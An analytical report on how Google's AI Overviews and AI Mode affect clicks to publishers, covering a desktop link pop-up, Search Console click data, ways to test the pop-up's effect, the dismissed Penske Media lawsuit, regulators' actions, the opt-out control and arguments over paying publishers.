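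The improvement may not have lasted. Search Engine Journal's *The State Of Search In 2026* (2026), using second-quarter data from Datos and SparkToro, said in its headline that zero-click searches were at "an all-time high". If that refers to the same measure, the zero-click share rose past its December level within months, while the pop-up was in use. This doesn't prove that the pop-up failed, since zero-click searches might have risen even more without it.

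SparkToro's zero-click figure of 68% for early 2026 is much higher than Datos's 22%, partly because the two measure different things. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes SparkToro's figure as the share of searches where the user didn't click through to a publicly available website. A search followed immediately by another search probably counts as zero-click in SparkToro's figure but not in Datos's.

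The 68% covers January to April, so it can't isolate the pop-up's effect either. According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro assumed that only a third of searches were on desktop computers. If 41% of those had an AI Overview, the pop-up could have appeared on about 14% of all searches. Doubling clicks on cited pages in those searches, from 3 to 6 per 100, would add only 0.4 clicks per 100 searches overall. AI Mode would make little difference, since SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* found that only 0.34% of searches reached it.

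Data from websites themselves show no sign of a recovery. The SEO software company Ahrefs tracks the sources of traffic to more than 75,000 sites. *Less Than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* reports that Google's share of that traffic fell by about 22% from June 2025 to May 2026. But that share can also fall because other sources grow, and comparing two months almost a year apart could miss a small rise in the spring.

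### What site owners could see in Search Console

Publishers couldn't measure the pop-ups' effect on clicks in their own data. As PPC Land reported, Google confirmed in June 2025 that clicks from AI Mode counted towards a site's ordinary search totals. In May 2026, Search Console still didn't separate AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary results. A site owner who saw 500 extra clicks in March couldn't tell whether they came from a pop-up or from a better position in the results.

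On 3 June, Google began to report separately how often a site's pages appear in AI answers, broken down by date, country and device (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The report did not include clicks. It also can't be used to compare the pop-up with the old links, because its data go back only to 18 May, according to Durante in *AI Search Data Is Now in Google Search Console*. By then, the pop-up was three months old and the link changes of 6 May were also in place.

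Google first gave the report to some sites in the UK. In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) reported that many more sites had it, still without clicks. On 2 November, Google still had nothing to announce about adding more data, even though a UK compliance date was approaching (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*).

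Click data started to become available to sites worldwide on 1 December. Southern reported that the topics of the searches were still to come. Schwartz (2026) writes in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google withholds the exact wording of searches for privacy reasons. Site owners can now see how many people reach them from AI answers, but one report covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google doesn't describe a way to separate clicks in pop-ups from clicks on inline links.

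An AI Overview on a news topic can contain a box of headlines called Top Stories. Steven Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, also found that Google's help pages don't explain whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a newspaper could have a good AI click-through rate even though few readers click the links that cite it as a source.

### The first click-through rates from AI answers

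When Google introduced the new data, it reported in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026) that 50% of sites appearing in AI features every day had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This figure counts a hobby blog and a national newspaper equally, so it can be true even if most AI links on the web have a lower click-through rate than ordinary links.

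The first outside checks were less favourable than Google's claim. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026) combined data from about ten sites and found roughly 250,000 clicks from 165 million impressions, a click-through rate of 0.15%. One site accounted for 93% of the impressions, and without it the rate would be about 0.7%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Search Engine Roundtable itself had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in Search overall.

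Southern (2026) also checked ten sites in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*. A week later, in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, Southern (2026) again found that AI links had a lower click-through rate than ordinary results across the site as a whole. But when Southern compared the same pages, AI links had a higher rate for every type of page except homepages.

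Both results can be right, because people who search for a site by name usually click on its homepage. Suppose a site's articles get 100 clicks from 10,000 ordinary impressions (1%) and its homepage gets 800 from 2,000 (40%). In AI answers, the articles get 150 clicks from 10,000 impressions (1.5%) and the homepage gets 5 from 100 (5%). The articles have a higher click rate in AI answers, but the site's overall rate is 7.5% in ordinary results and only 1.5% in AI answers.

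*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) offers the most relevant comparison for publishers, though Wilson-Beales admits the sample isn't representative. Between the two periods, AI impressions rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most of them. Clicks may still have risen on some of these sites, as in Seer's October data.

These rates don't show the pop-up's effect, because there is no earlier AI rate to compare them with. They may also overstate how well the new design works, because Google seems to count a link in a pop-up as shown only once someone opens the pop-up.

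Some readers who click through from an AI answer would have found the site anyway, so not every such click is an extra visit. When the site in Southern's November report opted out of AI features, its regular listings may have gained some clicks from readers who would otherwise have come through an AI answer.

### A test that would settle the question

Google could measure the pop-up's effect by randomly assigning desktop users to the old side panel or the pop-up during the same weeks, with the same AI answers and ads. Since the February release also changed the icons, four groups would be better than two: the old icons and panel, only the new icons, only the pop-up, and both changes.

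The test's main measure should be clicks to outside websites, counted per user rather than per search because a new design could change how often people search. Separate counts of hovers and of clicks on cited pages, organic results and ads would show which meaning of "more engaging" was right. The test should run for several weeks, since people may hover over a new feature at first out of curiosity. Google could publish the percentage differences, with margins of error, without revealing how many searches it handles.

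An outside team could attempt something similar with a browser extension that blocks the pop-up and lists the sources at the side. The difficulty is the number of people it would need. A common rule of thumb for the searches required in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of searches that lead to a click and d is the smallest change the test should detect. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

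If the pop-up raised clicks on cited pages by a fifth, from 3 to 3.6 per 100 searches, an experiment would need about 13,000 searches per group to detect the increase. Detecting the same 0.6 extra clicks in total organic clicks would take about 88,000 per group, because about 27% of searches lead to an organic click. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment each made roughly 40 searches with an AI Overview in two weeks, so the first test would take about 325 people per group and the second about 2,200. The real numbers would be higher, because one person's searches tend to resemble each other. Google has enough users to run both tests. An academic team could probably measure clicks on cited pages, but measuring the total, which matters more to publishers as a group, would be much more expensive.

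### Comparing desktop with phones

A publisher can run a weaker test by comparing its own desktop and phone clicks, because the pop-up appeared only on desktop. Suppose desktop clicks from Google rose from 10,000 in the four weeks before 17 February to 10,400 in the four weeks after, while phone clicks from Google fell 2%, from 20,000 to 19,600. If desktop clicks would otherwise also have fallen 2%, to 9,800, the pop-up brought 600 extra clicks, a rise of about 6%.

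This comparison should use clicks instead of click-through rates, because the logging error affected impressions until late April. It should also end before the link changes of 6 May, which came about 11 weeks after the release.

The biggest problem is that the effect would probably be too small to see. If AI answers bring 8% of a site's desktop clicks, a 20% increase in those clicks adds only 1.6% to the total, or 160 clicks in the example. Most sites' traffic varies by more than that from month to month. A site that gets 21% of its clicks from AI features, as Southern's seemed to, would be more likely to notice the change, because its total would rise by about 4%.

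Desktop and phone traffic also change for different reasons. Many people use a desktop at work and a phone at home, so a public holiday affects the two differently. The US holiday Presidents' Day fell on 16 February, the day before the release, which could have lowered desktop clicks in the "before" period and made the pop-up look more effective than it was. A change in Google's rankings or a big news story could also affect one device more than the other.

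Phones are an imperfect control group for the desktop pop-up because they got the clearer icons too. Comparing the two devices isolates the pop-up's effect if the icons raised clicks equally on both. If the icons worked better on phones, the comparison would understate the pop-up's effect.

A publisher could reduce some of these problems by checking whether desktop and phone clicks diverged in the same weeks of 2025, if it still has the figures. It could also compare pages that AI Overviews often cite with pages they rarely cite. A real effect should show up mainly on desktop and mainly for the cited pages. But Search Console has no record of which pages AI Overviews cited in February, so the publisher would need citation data from a tool that was tracking AI answers at the time.

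Pooling data from many publishers would even out some of the random variation and help show whether one site's gain was another's loss, at least among the participating sites. The new AI reports should make this much easier the next time Google changes its links on only one kind of device, because publishers will have data on clicks from AI answers before the change.

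## What publishers wanted instead of clearer links

On 17 February, the day Google released the pop-up, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, posted on LinkedIn about opting out of AI Overviews rather than about the pop-up. A Google executive had called letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews a "huge engineering project". Bannister replied that Google was also planning to hire tens of thousands of engineers and spend "literally a trillion dollars on chips and power", according to PPC Land.

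The pop-up gives publishers links that people notice. Bannister wanted a say in whether Google can use a site's articles in its AI answers, and other publishers want payment. Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Gisele Navarro, managing editor of HouseFresh, a site that tests air purifiers, published data showing that it had become more visible in AI Overviews while its visits fell. HouseFresh makes money only when visitors see ads or buy something, so the extra visibility earned it nothing.

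ITdaily's *Google makes links more visible in AI mode following criticism from publishers* presented the redesign as Google's response to complaints about lost traffic, but quoted no publisher on the new links. That month's lawsuits and complaints were about AI Overviews themselves, and clearer links would have settled few of them.

### What the reported losses measure

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in 2025, according to Chartbeat data cited in The Next Web's *Google’s AI Overviews killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks* (2026). PPC Land reports the same fall worldwide and a 38% fall in the United States from November 2024 to November 2025. These figures measure the visits publishers care about, but they include losses from every cause. The US comparison also starts in the month of a presidential election, when people search for more news than usual,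 so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

The 33% is hard to reconcile with Chartbeat's figures by publisher size, which show a two-year fall of 22% for large publishers and 60% for small ones. Large sites have most of the traffic, so the total should have fallen by only slightly more than 22%. Perhaps the 33% is an average that gives every site equal weight, or medium-sized publishers also had large falls.

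Digital Content Next, whose members include many large publishers, reported smaller losses. The Next Web wrote that most members lost between 1% and 25% of their traffic, though some lost more than 75%. The median loss was 10% in a year, close to Chartbeat's result for large publishers, which works out to about 12% a year.

Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, said in London on 13 February that Google's total referrals had not decreased but were going to a wider range of sites. He said some visits that once went to large publishers might now go to "emerging news sources". Chartbeat's figures don't fit this well, since small publishers lost the most. However, newer sites that don't use Chartbeat could have gained.

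Other numbers in the debate don't count visits. The analytics firm NewzDash found that web search's share of the traffic Google sends to news publishers fell from 51% in 2023 to 27% in late 2025. Most of the remaining traffic came from Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Search's share would have fallen just as far if search visits had stayed the same and visits from Google's other services had nearly tripled.

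Ahrefs' 34.5% figure measures a drop in how often people click the top organic result, but publishers have cited it as a drop in traffic. In a year, that click-through rate fell from 7.3% to 2.6% for searches with an AI Overview, and from 5.6% to 3.1% for informational searches. If the rate for searches with an AI Overview had fallen only in proportion to the rate for informational searches, it would have been about 4.0%, and 2.6% is roughly a third lower than that. By June 2025, independent publishers were telling regulators about "traffic declines of 34.5% or more", in PPC Land's words. But a site whose top results lose a third of their clicks on some searches loses much less than a third of its traffic. The Next Web made the same mistake in a headline about Ahrefs' later figure of 58%, which is also a fall in the click-through rate of top-ranking pages.

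The largest individual losses are even harder to attribute to AI Overviews. The travel blog The Planet D stopped publishing after its traffic fell 90%. Its owners blame the drop on AI Overviews that repeated their tips. HouseFresh lost 95% of its Google traffic after a ranking update in September 2023, eight months before AI Overviews launched.

### Penske Media's lawsuit

The most detailed version of the publishers' case is Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 12 February, five days before the pop-up. Penske, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google in 2025 and filed the memorandum to ask the judge not to dismiss the case.

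Penske argued that publishers used to let Google copy their pages into its index for free, and in return Google sent them readers. Now, Penske said, Google also required them to let it use their articles in AI answers. Penske called this a "Hobson's Choice", a choice with only one real option, because publishers that refused would disappear from a search engine that a court had found to hold 89% of the market. "Almost all" of Penske's search visitors came from Google.

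On this account, Google pays Penske nothing for articles of a kind that other AI companies have paid tens of millions of dollars to license, and then uses those articles to answer questions that once brought readers to Penske's sites. More prominent links might reduce the loss of readers, but they would not make Google pay for the articles.

Penske overstated one point, because a site could already block Google from showing snippets of its text, which kept the site out of AI answers without removing it from search. But this also left the site's ordinary search results without a description, and PPC Land says it substantially reduced a publisher's visibility.

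Google replied that it had never promised anyone traffic, that AI Overviews improved its own product, and that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, seemed unconvinced at a hearing in August 2026. Jason Kint, the head of Digital Content Next, attended and quoted Mehta as saying that it "all seems really unfair". Search Engine Journal concluded from Kint's posts that the case might survive.

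On 30 September Mehta dismissed Penske's suit, along with a similar one from the education company Chegg. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* that Penske's main theory, reciprocal dealing, requires an agreement between the two sides, and Mehta found no sign of negotiated terms or commitments. Publishers had only expected traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement".

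When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would break the law, so Mehta did not reject Penske's account of its lost readers. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that he sympathized with journalists whose work Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", but thought Congress or regulators might be better suited to address the problem. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) overstated the ruling by reporting that antitrust laws "don't apply" to AI Overviews of news stories. According to Kint, Mehta had said in August that product improvements are not immune from those laws.

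In March, Mehta had already dismissed a suit by two owners of local newspapers, partly for a different reason. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reported that the owners had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) noted that the September ruling was open to appeal and left copyright undecided. A publisher could still argue in a separate case that the summaries copy its work unlawfully.

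### What regulators were asking for

In Europe, publishers were trying to get control and payment through regulators. On 9 December 2025, the European Commission had opened an investigation into whether Google used publishers' content without paying them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse. On 28 January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search. The CMA was still taking comments when the pop-up appeared.

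Google said on the day of the CMA's proposal that it was exploring such a control. Two weeks later Sulina Connal, who runs Google's news partnerships in Europe, called it a "huge engineering project". She told a London conference that the work was complex because AI is "integral to how search works". Google began testing a control less than four months later, so the work was evidently manageable. It could still have been a huge project, since Google may have been working on it for some time by then.

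The Commission was still investigating in the autumn. Over the summer it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with replies due by 28 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. Five French trade bodies complained to the Commission on 29 October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites and other online businesses, and object that publishers have no "effective control" over the use of their content. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement includes no traffic figures. The investigation could end in binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

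Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported that French newspapers had already gone to their national competition authority in August. They want the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, and hope to build on a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

### The opt-out control

In June, Google began testing a switch in Search Console that lets site owners decide whether their pages can appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, and whether Google can use those pages to help write the answers. Google warned that sites that opt out would get no traffic or impressions from these features, but promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. The test began with some site owners in the UK, where regulators were ordering Google to let publishers restrict the use of their content,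 according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

This is most of what Bannister had asked for. It also removes much of Penske's "Hobson's Choice" from then on, because a publisher can refuse AI Overviews and stay in ordinary search. It doesn't compensate anyone for past use or stop Google from showing an AI Overview above the publisher's result.

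Many publishers had said they wanted such a switch. In May, The Next Web reported that a third of publishers in a survey planned to block AI Overviews once they could. But they answered before they knew the terms. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, objected that site owners had to decide without seeing how many clicks they would give up. Southern later reported that click data for AI answers had started to become available on 1 December.

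By then, opting out had also become riskier for news sites. In July, Google began placing the Top Stories box inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, warned that a newspaper that kept its articles out of the AI summary might also lose its place in Top Stories. For a breaking story, that place could matter much more than the source links.

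The control was rolling out more widely by 1 August, according to *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026). *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that in October Google explained on its help page when the setting for one part of a site overrides the setting for the whole site. A newspaper could then, for example, keep its recipes in AI answers and remove its news.

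### One publisher's choice

If a gardening magazine that is often cited in AI Overviews opts out, someone who asks how to prune roses will still see an AI Overview, but Google will write it from other gardening sites and link to those.

Seer Interactive published figures that seem to show what the magazine would lose. They cover informational searches and count organic clicks for every million times that a brand's pages appeared:

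| Results page | Clicks per million impressions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI Overview | 33,500 |
| AI Overview that cites the brand | 20,743 |
| AI Overview that doesn't cite the brand | 9,445 |

The magazine would like to be in the top row, but opting out wouldn't put it there, because the AI Overview would remain. Opting out would move it from the middle row to the bottom one, and it would apparently lose 11,298 clicks per million impressions, more than half.

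The real loss would probably be smaller. Google doesn't choose which sites to cite at random, and the pages it cites may get more clicks because they rank higher, answer the question better or come from a brand that readers know. When someone searches for the magazine's own advice on roses, Google is likely to cite the magazine, but that person was likely to click on it anyway. An opted-out magazine would keep its reputation and, if Google keeps its promise, its ranking, while many of the sites in the bottom row had neither.

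Seer checked each search only once, so some brands it counted as cited in March may not have been cited then. Click rates also changed a lot during the year, which the averages don't show. In November 2025, cited brands got only about 7,600 clicks per million impressions, fewer than uncited brands averaged over the whole year. Seer says cited brands did better in every month, so uncited brands must have got even fewer clicks per million that November.

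The number of clicks the magazine would lose by opting out depends on how many people reach it through the AI Overview and how many of them would otherwise click its ordinary listing. Suppose 5,000 of its 20,743 clicks come through the AI Overview, and 1,000 of those readers would scroll down and click the ordinary listing instead. The magazine would then lose 4,000 clicks, or 19%. If all 5,000 would click the ordinary listing, it would lose none.

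The magazine could test this by taking out only its rose pages for two months, leaving its vegetable pages in, and comparing how total clicks in each section changed from the same months a year earlier. The test would be rough, since people search for roses and vegetables at different times of year, but it would be more relevant to the magazine than an average from 53 brands. The site in Southern's November report ran a similar test when it opted out to see how much traffic it would lose.

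### The case for opting out

A publisher gains most from opting out if Google can't easily replace its content. Hundreds of sites offer advice on pruning roses, so Google can do without any one of them. A newspaper that has a water company's leaked emails to itself is better placed, because if it opts out, Google has no other source for the story and curious readers have to visit the newspaper. This advantage may last only a few hours, because once other sites have rewritten the story, Google can summarise and link to their versions.

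Publishers would be in a stronger position if many opted out together. Agarwal and Sen note that AI answers may get worse if high-quality publishers broadly withhold their work. If all the good gardening sites left, Google might show a poor answer about roses or none at all, and the sites might get closer to the top row of Seer's table. But each publisher would then be tempted to return, because Google would have almost no other sites to cite. Publishers who agreed on a boycott could also face challenges under competition law.

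The CMA also expects that the right to refuse will strengthen publishers' position when they negotiate content deals with Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). That is plausible for a publisher whose absence would make Google's answers noticeably worse. The gardening magazine has little to bargain with, since the answers would be nearly as good without it.

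Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would restore much traffic, because an AI Overview keeps readers away from a publisher's site whether or not it uses the publisher's work. They also worry that opting out could eventually hurt a site's ranking in ordinary search results. Google has promised not to use the setting directly as a ranking signal, but a site that fewer people see may attract fewer links and fewer searches for its name.

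### The argument over payment

Some publishers already get money from Google. On 11 February, the Financial Times announced a deal covering "AI pilot projects" at the same conference where Connal spoke. The Guardian, The Washington Post, Der Spiegel and El País joined a commercial programme in December. Google is also testing payments to publishers whose content contributes significantly to some of its AI answers, according to Abu-Fadel.

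The argument for payment is that publishers bear the cost of gathering information, and AI Overviews let readers use it without visiting the sites, which earn money from visits. Other AI companies pay for similar material, so it has a market price. Google could also pay sites for supplying answers when clearer links wouldn't bring them visits. For example, a reader who only wants the date of a frost warning won't click, however good the pop-up is.

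A publisher's decision to stay in AI Overviews is weak evidence that the terms are fair, though Google could argue that publishers are now free to leave, so those who stay must find the arrangement worthwhile. The gardening magazine may stay because the AI Overview will appear anyway and being cited in it is better than being left out. It could still be worse off than if there were no AI Overview at all.

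Setting the right price is difficult because a visit is worth more than the ads on one page. Suppose a newspaper loses 1,000 visits to an AI Overview, and each would have earned 2 cents from ads. It loses $20. If one of those visitors would have taken out a $100 subscription, it loses another $100, and a payment that replaces only the advertising income would cover a sixth of the loss. Agarwal and Sen make the same point, citing subscriptions, reader data and brand recognition, and add that publishers who rely on licence fees could become dependent on Google. They think this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its licensing deal.

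Individual deals also leave out most publishers. Even with the Financial Times' lawyers and famous name, its chief executive described reaching the agreement as "a long road". A two-person travel blog can't negotiate with Google. When Google's Nick Fox was asked about struggling sites in December 2025, he declined to endorse a standard licence that would let them claim payment.

A fixed fee for each citation would pay small sites without requiring them to negotiate. Agarwal and Sen consider it a possible intermediate step, though it would not replace the relationships that publishers build with readers who visit. The fee could also give Google a reason to cite fewer sources, or to prefer forums and other sites that don't charge.
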